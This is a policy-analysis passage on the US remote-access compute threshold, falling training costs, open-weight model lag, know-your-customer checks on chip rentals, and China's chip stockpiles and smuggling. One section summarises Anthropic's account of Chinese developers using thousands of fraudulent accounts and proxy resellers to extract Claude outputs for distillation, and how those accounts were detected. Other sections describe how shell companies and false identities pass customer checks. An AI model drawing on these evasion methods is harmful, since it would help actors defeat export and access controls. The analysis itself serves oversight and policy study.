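The remote-access rule's license requirement starts above 12 million TPP, which is 758 H100s or 334 B200s. In complete machines, National Law Review puts this at 95 eight-chip H100 servers or five GB200 racks, which contain 72 B200s each. Four racks come to about 10.4 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Ninety-five H100 servers draw roughly one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts. The new rule can therefore apply to a customer who uses a small part of a single building.

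Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, 758 H100s can perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about a ninth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, and slightly more than Evo 2 needed. Renting the chips would cost $4.9 million. Because TPP already accounts for the speed of each chip, 334 B200s at the same utilisation give almost the same total.

This calculation assumes that the chips run without interruption, that the software keeps them 40 percent busy and that training uses 16-bit numbers. At 30 percent utilisation the total falls to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, could in principle double it to 4.7 × 10^24, although real gains are smaller. The number of days matters most, because the threshold has no time limit. Here is how long the same 758 chips would take to match the compute of some known models, with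 16-bit numbers:

| Model | Epoch's estimate in FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 162 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 224 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

The threshold is therefore only a mild limit on building a competent model. A company with the skill could stay one chip below it and still train something like DeepSeek-V3.2 in under six months. The threshold seriously limits competing at the frontier, because the leading developers would have replaced their models several times before the company's own was ready.

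It is also tiny compared with the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, at the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, enough to fill more than 2,600 clusters of this size. Epoch also finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months.

### How quickly the requirements fall

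Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, through better model designs, data and training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, or a gain of roughly 3x a year. Epoch AI estimates about 6x a year. It combines data on training compute with scores on its Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale built from many benchmarks, and statistically separates the frontier improvement due to more compute from that due to better software.

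Some estimates are higher still, at 16 to 60x a year, but they apply to catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached. A follower can copy published methods and train its model on the output of stronger ones (distillation), so part of its saving comes from compute that the leader has already used.

Suppose a model took C FLOP to train, an actor has a budget of B, and efficiency improves by a factor of g a year. The task fits the budget after

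ln(C / B) / ln(g) years.

GPT-4 took nine times the 90-day budget of 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-5 took about 28 times as much. Counting from each model's release:

| Efficiency gain per year | GPT-4-sized task fits after | GPT-5-sized task fits after |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 6x | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 16x | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 60x | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so even under the slowest estimate, a model of its quality would fit the budget by spring 2025. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the dates range from summer 2026 to summer 2028. Analysts using 3x and 60x would disagree about whether the threshold still prevents anyone from building a model of GPT-5's quality today.

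The record suggests that the 3x estimate is too low for followers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's index, against 126 for the first GPT-4, and used a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores only two points lower, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. That would be faster than even the 60x estimate, though it depends on a speculative figure for GPT-5's compute. Grok 4 scores 147, one point above DeepSeek-V3.2, but apparently used 120 times as much compute. Such differences depend on how well a developer uses its chips as well as on when it builds the model, so an actor's compute budget is only a loose guide to the model it could build.

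The cost of running models is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from historical prices that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by 5 to 10x a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. It has kept falling while chip rents have risen, since a smaller model can now do what used to take a larger one. Epoch reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as many agents as before.

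These changes reduce the compute needed for each activity in the table, at different speeds, while the threshold stays at 12 million TPP. A customer just below the threshold can therefore do more each year, and more customers will reach it as AI use grows. The number of models above a fixed training threshold also rises, in one scenario projected by Epoch AI, from about 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 by the start of 2030. A government that keeps its threshold fixed has more and more customers to examine, but raising it to keep the number manageable exempts increasingly capable models.

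### Who benefits from better efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency gains do not necessarily make control of compute pointless, because they have two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every actor, including the largest, achieve more with the compute it already has.

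They illustrate this with actors who invest different amounts in compute. As efficiency improves, the largest investor is the first to train a model with some new capability X. An actor with a moderate budget can train one later, but by then the largest investor has models that perform substantially better.

For example, suppose capability X takes 10^26 FLOP today, and one company can afford that much while another can afford only 10^24. The second company has to wait about 2.6 years to reach X if efficiency improves 6x a year, or about 4.2 years if it improves 3x a year. By then, the first company can do what would take 10^28 FLOP today on the same budget, so it is still a hundred times ahead.

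Whether the wait makes anyone safer depends on the kind of danger. In a contest between companies or armies, relative position matters a lot, and a rival may gain little by reaching a level the leader has already passed. The leader might also use the time to prepare, for instance by using the better model to find and repair software flaws. But some harms depend on an absolute level of capability. If X were enough to help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it would still be dangerous when a large company had a better model, unless that model had helped to build a defence. Restricting compute delays access to such a capability by a few years at most.

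The argument also assumes that each actor trains its own model. An actor that can download one doesn't have to wait until training becomes efficient enough for it to afford.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only a few months. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months. It later estimated a lag of four months for the period since January 2026. That equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

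These averages probably understate the open models' lag somewhat, because developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would turn four months into seven or eight. It also notes that researchers often test open models through outside companies that may run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is. Epoch's figures for particular skills are close to the adjusted lag. In October 2026 it found the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.

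AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the lag in cyber capabilities between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. The period ends permanently when a comparable open-weight model is released, because nobody can recall it.

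An actor content with a model half a year old can therefore ignore the first two rows of the table, since it needs only enough compute to run and fine-tune the model. This could change if the companies that release strong open-weight models stopped, as they are free to do. The models already released would remain available, but an actor that wanted a newer unrestricted model would again have to train it, steal it or wait.

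### What runs at home

The largest open-weight models need several data-center chips to run, but smaller ones are not far behind in capability. Epoch found in August 2025 that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on the same graduate-level science questions, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

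Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. In Epoch's data, for example, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored about 61 percent on the science questions, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, the Xiaomi model scored 59 percent and Claude scored 77 percent. Someone using the small model for a long or unusual task would probably notice the difference.

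Gaming cards are also cheap to rent. SMM reports that a Chinese platform offers the older RTX 4090 for 1.92 yuan an hour, less than 30 US cents. At such prices, checking a customer's identity could cost more than the customer spends in a week.

### Training over the internet

The chips used to train a large model usually sit close together because they have to exchange updates constantly, several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Newer methods let groups of chips work alone for longer and exchange less data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a large company using these methods to train one model across several of its own sites and volunteers and small firms using them to pool their hardware over the internet. The large company remains as visible to a government as before, but no single provider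 could identify everyone in the pool.

So far the internet projects have been small. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens across three continents. The approximation used above gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fortieth of what 758 H100s could do in 90 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing by around 20x a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. At that pace it would grow 1,000-fold in less than two and a half years. Epoch nonetheless thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. They would struggle to find and keep enough people with enough chips to match the leading companies, which spend billions of dollars on theirs.

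However, an actor can benefit from these methods without working at the frontier or using volunteers. The methods also make structuring easier, which weakens Heim and colleagues' doubts about it. The remote-access rule counts digitally linked data centers together, but a provider that sees only its own customer may not know about the link. Two clusters just under the threshold could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 80 days, plus any delay from the slower connection.

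## Whether identity checks stop customers who lie

An identity check can fail because the provider never asks who the customer is or because it believes a false answer. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens at companies that rent out AI chips. The best evidence comes from older industries with a duty to know their customers, and it mostly shows how often firms ask customers who they are.

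### Asking for an anonymous company

One large field experiment involved shell companies, which do no real business but can own property, hold bank accounts and sign contracts for whoever controls them. International standards require that the authorities can find a shell company's real owner. Few public registers recorded owners at the time of the experiment, so in practice the authorities depended on the firms that set companies up for clients. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries by sending 7,466 emails.

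They wrote as 21 invented consultants, each of whom wanted a confidential company and asked which identity documents the firm required. A random draw decided which version of the email a firm received. In the baseline version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption version came from a country like Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and the consultant worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen or Palestine and worked for Muslim charities from Saudi Arabia. Another version offered extra money for confidentiality. The main international sample gave these results:

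| Client | Emails | Certified ID demanded | Some ID demanded | No ID demanded | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption | 429 | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The baseline client received one offer of an anonymous company for every 11.5 emails. A client who showed signs of corruption needed about as many emails (11.3), while one who showed signs of terrorism needed 18.5. An email takes a few minutes to write, so even the apparent terrorist financier could have found a willing firm in an afternoon.

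Firms that became warier mostly stopped replying rather than asking for more documents. Of those that replied, 34 percent demanded certified documents from the baseline client, 33 percent from the corruption client and 37 percent from the terrorism client, so suspicious clients who got an answer faced about the same checks as everyone else. Most of the failures to reply had nothing to do with risk, since 91 percent of the international firms that never replied also ignored a later, harmless inquiry. But firms were assigned emails at random, so the extra 13 percentage points of failures to reply to the terrorism client probably reflect suspicion.

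Results varied far more by country than by client. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, 41.5 percent of those that replied asked for no identity documents. The United States did not license such firms. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues conclude that identity rules work where governments license and audit these firms.

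### Banks, and a second round ten years later

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested the world's internationally connected banks in a similar way, using real shell companies they had set up. Some companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they replied, offered an account and properly identified the owner at nearly the same rates for both groups.

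*Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an earlier conference draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that the banks answered 22.7 percent of 15,563 emails. They more often refused clients who had a link to Pakistan or openly demanded secrecy, but they did not ask the other risky clients for more proof. The size of the client's business, $500,000 or $30 million, made no significant difference. Findley and colleagues think bank staff follow a fixed routine for new accounts instead of assessing each customer.

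Stricter rules do not seem to have helped much. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the original shell-company test with about 5,400 new approaches made in 2020 and 2021. Of the new approaches, 10 percent led to an offer without any identity document, up from 8.7 percent a decade earlier. They call the comparison tentative because the two pools of firms differed. Several governments had meanwhile opened public registers of company owners, but these registers accept whatever the owner declares. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. A compute provider that looks up a customer's owners in such a register may therefore find only false information that the customer supplied.

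### What carries over to renting chips

A customer who is refused by one firm can try another. If each approach has a chance p of reaching a firm that doesn't check, and the approaches are independent, the chance of finding at least one such firm in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 5.4 percent chance of success, the figure for the terrorism client, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43 percent in ten attempts and 94 percent in fifty. Nobody knows the chance per attempt for compute providers. But fewer providers can supply larger rentals, so shopping around should work much better for small customers than for large ones.

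The banks were free to adapt their checks to the risk each customer posed, but they hardly did so. Some of the companies that commented on the American plans in 2021 wanted the same freedom. Requiring the same documents from every customer above a certain size would probably work better, since it fits the way large organisations already handle new accounts.

None of these studies shows how often firms detect false documents. The invented consultants never sent documents, and signing legal papers in their names would have been a crime. A firm may also check the wrong person, because the hired director of a front company can show a genuine passport. Findley and colleagues point out that a bank has to establish both who someone is and whether that person really owns the company.

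### The checks providers already run

Companies that rent out servers already screen new customers, largely to make sure they get paid. Someone with a stolen card can run up a large bill overnight, and the provider loses the money when the cardholder disputes the charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the text of the proposal, reports industry statements that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account but normally require an email address and a payment method. A valid card is some evidence that the provider will be paid, but it reveals little about who controls the customer.

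The largest cloud providers generally give new accounts little or no access to AI chips until staff approve a request, and they negotiate big contracts in person. Some small GPU marketplaces let customers start using a chip within minutes and accept cryptocurrency. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president, found in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that small and mid-sized providers don't always have tools to prevent fraud or account takeovers. The reasons include cost and disagreement among providers about which tools work. Some providers may also avoid looking for abuse because finding it on their own servers can attract lawsuits and regulators.

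A customer can also avoid the sign-up check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market in stolen login details for cloud accounts, many of which are dormant. The account's owner passed the check honestly, perhaps years before the theft. Resellers can also be a route to access. NSTAC heard that their security is often weaker than that of the clouds they resell, and that one reseller may manage dozens of customers' accounts.

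"Bulletproof" hosts knowingly rent servers to criminals and protect them from complaints and the police. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense*, guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners, reports that these hosts increasingly resell capacity they have stolen or leased from legitimate providers, which may not know this is happening. If the host leases in its own name, the provider can verify its customer correctly and still not know who uses the servers. Checks on direct customers can work here only if the provider also requires those customers to identify their own customers.

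### False accounts at AI laboratories

Developers of hosted models have faced deception on a much larger scale. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting access anyway to train their own models on Claude's answers. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax.

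The developers bought this access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which would hardly look unusual for an honest business.

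Anthropic caught the campaigns mainly through the accounts' behaviour. The accounts sent thousands of similar prompts targeting the same narrow skill, and groups of them shared payment methods and sent requests at the same times. Anthropic then used technical data to trace the campaigns to particular companies, and in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but only after millions of exchanges. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes the fraudsters used most.

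This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three developers and supports export controls on chips. But according to Just Security, OpenAI has reported the problem too, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

The episode shows that companies barred because of their ownership can get thousands of false accounts when each account needs only a little service. A training run is much harder to split among thousands of small accounts. But a compute provider has less evidence to work with than Anthropic had. It can see shared payment methods and internet addresses, but it normally doesn't read what its customers are computing.

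### The objection that only honest customers comply

NSTAC concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. The state-backed groups that most worry investigators are also the most likely to pass as Americans, or to break into other people's servers instead of renting them. A rule aimed only at foreigners would give these groups another reason to pose as Americans. The committee also heard that demand for false credentials would increase identity fraud, and that some hackers would move to foreign providers that don't cooperate with American investigators.

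As early as 2021, some commenters on the plans argued that hackers were savvy enough to avoid identity checks. Honest customers would still have to hand over personal data. Those living under authoritarian governments might fear that their security services would get it. Others might switch to Chinese clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's.

Identity checks could fall heavily on honest customers because they far outnumber hackers. Suppose a provider has a million small customers, of whom 100 are hackers, and a check stops half the hackers and wrongly delays 1 percent of everyone else. It would stop 50 hackers and delay about 10,000 honest customers. A provider with 200 very large customers and the same error rate would delay about two honest ones, and could easily telephone them.

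In the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the original argument for Order 13984, which was that hackers change servers quickly and hide behind foreign resellers. Identity records could help investigators trace them even if the records didn't stop the attack. Some officials also told NSTAC that standard records would make threats easier to monitor. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* also mentions deterrence, since criminals don't want anyone to connect their names with their activities.

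The Bureau accepted that compliance would cost some providers money. It proposed to consider a provider's size and risks, and to exempt providers with an approved program against abuse. Providers could also suggest alternatives, such as a consortium to fight abuse.

Neither side had much data. One government official told the committee of having no data on whether identity checks would be useful, and the committee saw no rigorous study of the trade-offs. Its conclusion still seems right for capable hackers, who need only a cheap server for a short time, but it may be too pessimistic about careless ones. If demand for false credentials grows, as the committee expects, some hackers will buy something they now do without, and each seller could talk to the police. A false statement on an identity form can also give prosecutors an additional charge, though this matters only to people the police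 can reach.

### Why large and lasting rentals are harder to disguise

The committee was asked about hacking, and its argument does not easily apply to a customer who wants hundreds of chips for months. Renting 758 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.9 million. A provider could spend $20,000 investigating that customer, including visiting its office and speaking to its bank, and add only 0.4 percent to the bill. It cannot justify that expense for a customer who spends $90.

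A customer of this size also needs a believable explanation of why it wants millions of dollars' worth of computing and where the money comes from. A shell company bought last month, with no staff, products or past revenue, would raise questions that it might never face if it rented only a small amount.

A customer that lies about its identity is also more likely to be caught the longer it stays, because the provider may notice where engineers log in, who asks for technical help and which company pays the bills. Suppose the provider has a 10 percent chance of discovering the deception each month. The customer then has a 73 percent chance of going undetected for three months, and a 57 percent chance for the 162 days that 758 H100s would need to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so a customer that is caught can resume training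 once it finds other chips, provided it stored a copy elsewhere.

These are reasons to expect better checks, but nobody has shown that providers carry them out. The banks gave a client with a $30 million business no more scrutiny than one with $500,000. That result covers only the first exchange of emails, and a bank might check more closely before it opens an account. A provider with empty data centers might prefer not to question its biggest customer. The American remote-access rule counters that temptation by putting the provider's future supply of chips at risk.

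The hardest case is an established company in a third country that rents chips in its own name and uses them for someone else under a private contract. Its passports, accounts and owners are all genuine, so an ownership check finds nothing wrong. American law may well forbid the arrangement, but to detect it the provider has to ask whom the work is for and then verify the answer.

### Who can afford a convincing false identity

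The cost of a lie depends on how closely the provider looks. For a few chips, a new email address and somebody else's payment card may be enough. For hundreds, the customer probably needs a company with a history, people to speak for it and a clean source of money. Here are rough estimates of whether different actors could pass a competent check under a false identity:

| Actor | 1 to 8 chips, under $1,000 | 20 to 200 chips for a month, $43,000 to $430,000 | 758 chips for 90 days, $4.9 million |
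|---|---|---|---|
| State intelligence agency | Easily | Easily | Probably, with time to prepare |
| Large company barred from renting | Easily | Probably | Perhaps, most likely through a genuine company elsewhere |
| Criminal hacking group | Easily | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Terrorist group | Probably | With difficulty | Almost never |
| Lone individual | Often | Rarely | No |

A state can issue real passports in false names and run a front company for years before using it. At the invented price of $50,000 used earlier, a front would add only 1 percent to the cost of the largest rental in the table. A large company can afford a front too, but many of its employees would have to keep the secret, and it could lose foreign sales and suppliers if one employee talked.

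Successful ransomware gangs may have $4.9 million, but often in cryptocurrency whose origin they can't explain. A large, careful provider would ask where the money came from, while a small marketplace might not. Most terrorist groups would struggle to raise that much and to move it through banks that screen for them by name.

A person acting alone usually has little reason to lie. Someone without a criminal record who wants $90 worth of computing can rent it under their own name, because the name wouldn't alarm the provider.

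## Governments: domestic chips, stockpiles and smuggled hardware

Armies and intelligence services have good reasons not to rent chips from foreign companies. Another government could search the building that holds their data, and the provider could cut them off during a crisis. Whether KYC constrains a government therefore depends mostly on the chips it already owns or can get without renting. China has enough chips for almost anything its armed forces are likely to want. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no advanced chip industry and depend on imports.

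### How many chips China has

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, adds up the AI chips available to China around the end of 2025. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
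| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100-equivalents are therefore inside China. The rest are in foreign data centers, where the customers are mainly companies.

After each American ban, Nvidia designed a new chip that it could lawfully sell to China. Chinese customers could buy the A100 until October 2022, and they probably bought about 198,000. Over the next year they bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which had slower connections between chips but roughly the same computing speed as the originals. After the Commerce Department restricted those, Nvidia sold China 1.5 million H20s. These add only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's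 arithmetic power. But the H20 exchanges data with its memory quickly, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models.

Lawful purchases are the most certain part of the count because they are based on sales figures from public companies, though these figures don't show how many of the older chips have since burned out. Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100-equivalents of the domestic chips, and nine smaller designers supplied the rest.

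A companion analysis by ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese AI services would need for the work they do. It also arrived at 2.8 million, though its writer admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader of the first analysis pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS (1.59 × 10^21 operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to operations on 16-bit numbers, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, a little below the estimate for chips inside China.

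Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. On paper, the 2026 chips equal 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will produce this year. Epoch based its production estimate on the supply of memory, which limits how many chips Huawei can make. About 430,000 of the chips use stockpiled Samsung memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Another 80,000 depend on more recently smuggled memory. Without these two groups of chips, Huawei's output would equal roughly 500,000 H100s.

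Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve less in practice than these figures suggest, but they can still do serious work. Huawei claims to have deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of its 910C chip, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 chips, like the system Epoch describes, one supernode is equivalent to about 295 H100s, and three exceed the remote-access rule's threshold. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

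### How analysts estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, but the two ranges overlap widely.

Epoch made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. One begins with chips that prosecutors or journalists believe smugglers diverted from lawful buyers. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces the number because some allegations are false and some of the chips never reached China, then increases it to account for smuggling that nobody detected. Suppose half of the 282,000 arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling. The total is then

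282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 564,000,

close to Epoch's median of about 530,000 from this method. If investigators detect only 10 percent, the total is 1.4 million, and if they detect 80 percent, it is 176,000. Epoch considers that whole range of detection rates plausible. It chose a central rate of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the most important number in the calculation comes from other crimes.

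The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of about 700,000, with an even wider range.

Much of this approach comes from an earlier study by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk also used CNAS's figure for 2024. The three estimates therefore share assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

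Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but countries' trade records also often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

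Most of this evidence traces smuggled chips only as far as a broker or a buyer's front company, so it cannot show how many the Chinese state uses. When the customer is known, it may be a business with no obvious military role. For example, one broker arranged a $120 million order for an electrical appliance company.

### What investigators have alleged and proved

Two cases account for about nine tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents:

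| Case | Alleged or missing chips | H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | 111,000 | Criminal investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | One plea deal, two others charged |

The US Department of Justice accuses three people, Liaw, Chang and Sun, of conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers made by Supermicro, an American company, to buyers in China. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that lacked the capacity to use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China, in April and May 2025.

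Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that served Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch considers that the missing 50,000 may have been smuggled, but also that possibly none were.

Megaspeed denies breaking any law. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company says six months of inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia also maintains that investigators debunked the smuggling claims last year.

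In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed that they were conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, as The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports. Singapore confirmed that it had investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

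The Financial Times has described how Megaspeed may have passed Nvidia's own customer checks. Server makers that buy from Nvidia in bulk must show that their customers have three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which summarises the investigation, says a Chinese executive with Hong Kong residency bought the Singapore unit of an offshore Chinese gaming business in 2023 and renamed it Megaspeed. Because the company already existed, it may have had the three years of records required. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of Megaspeed's chips later went to China.

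The best-established figure is 0.6 percent of the alleged total. Epoch infers from the plea deal in the Hao Global case that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, though, and may prove that many more chips were smuggled.

### Why the state can have enough when China is short

Chinese companies cannot get all the chips they want, and domestic factories cannot make up the difference, according to industry sources in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The army may still have enough, because it needs far fewer chips than the companies do.

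Here is an invented but fairly ambitious set of military and intelligence uses, based on the compute table earlier in the report:

| Use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Run 100,000 AI agents at once | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Train a new mid-sized model every 90 days | 1,400 to 1,900 |
| Give 100 laboratories an eight-chip server each | 800 |
| Total | 4,200 to 22,700 |

The higher total is about 1.3 percent of the compute inside China. Even without any smuggled chips, and with the lowest figures in the ranges for lawful purchases and domestic chips, China would have 955,000 H100-equivalents, and the state would need 2.4 percent of them. Huawei's estimated production for 2026 would supply the higher total in nine or ten days, or in less than three weeks if its chips achieved only half their specified performance.

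Suppose Chinese users want 3 million H100-equivalents and have 1.8 million. If everyone received the same share of what they wanted, that share would be 60 percent. If the state takes its 22,700 first, everyone else still gets 59.7 percent. The government could therefore give the army priority with almost no effect on companies.

Training the largest models would take more chips. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, equivalent to 18 percent of Huawei's output this year. The state could probably collect that many chips, but it would have to take them from the companies that know how to train such a model, so it might do better to let one of them train it.

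Beijing already influences which chips companies use. Asia Financial reports that government guidance requires new data-center projects with any state funding to use only AI chips made in China. It also cites a report, based on accounts from two ByteDance employees, that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. A government that can do this to one of China's largest technology companies could presumably ask it to set aside a few thousand chips. The funding rule also makes state-funded data centers less dependent on American suppliers, but somewhat reduces their performance.

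### Military laboratories that buy and rent a few chips

Chinese institutions with military ties still look for Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *China’s military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* reports that a Reuters review of public tenders from early 2024 found military bodies, state institutes and universities buying small batches. Buying banned American chips is legal in China, so some buyers published their purchases.

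Bloomberg found that at least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces or defence industry were seeking Nvidia H200s, and that more than 25 universities and laboratories were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. Many wanted as little as one eight-chip server, which an analyst told Bloomberg was enough to adapt a leading open-weight model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

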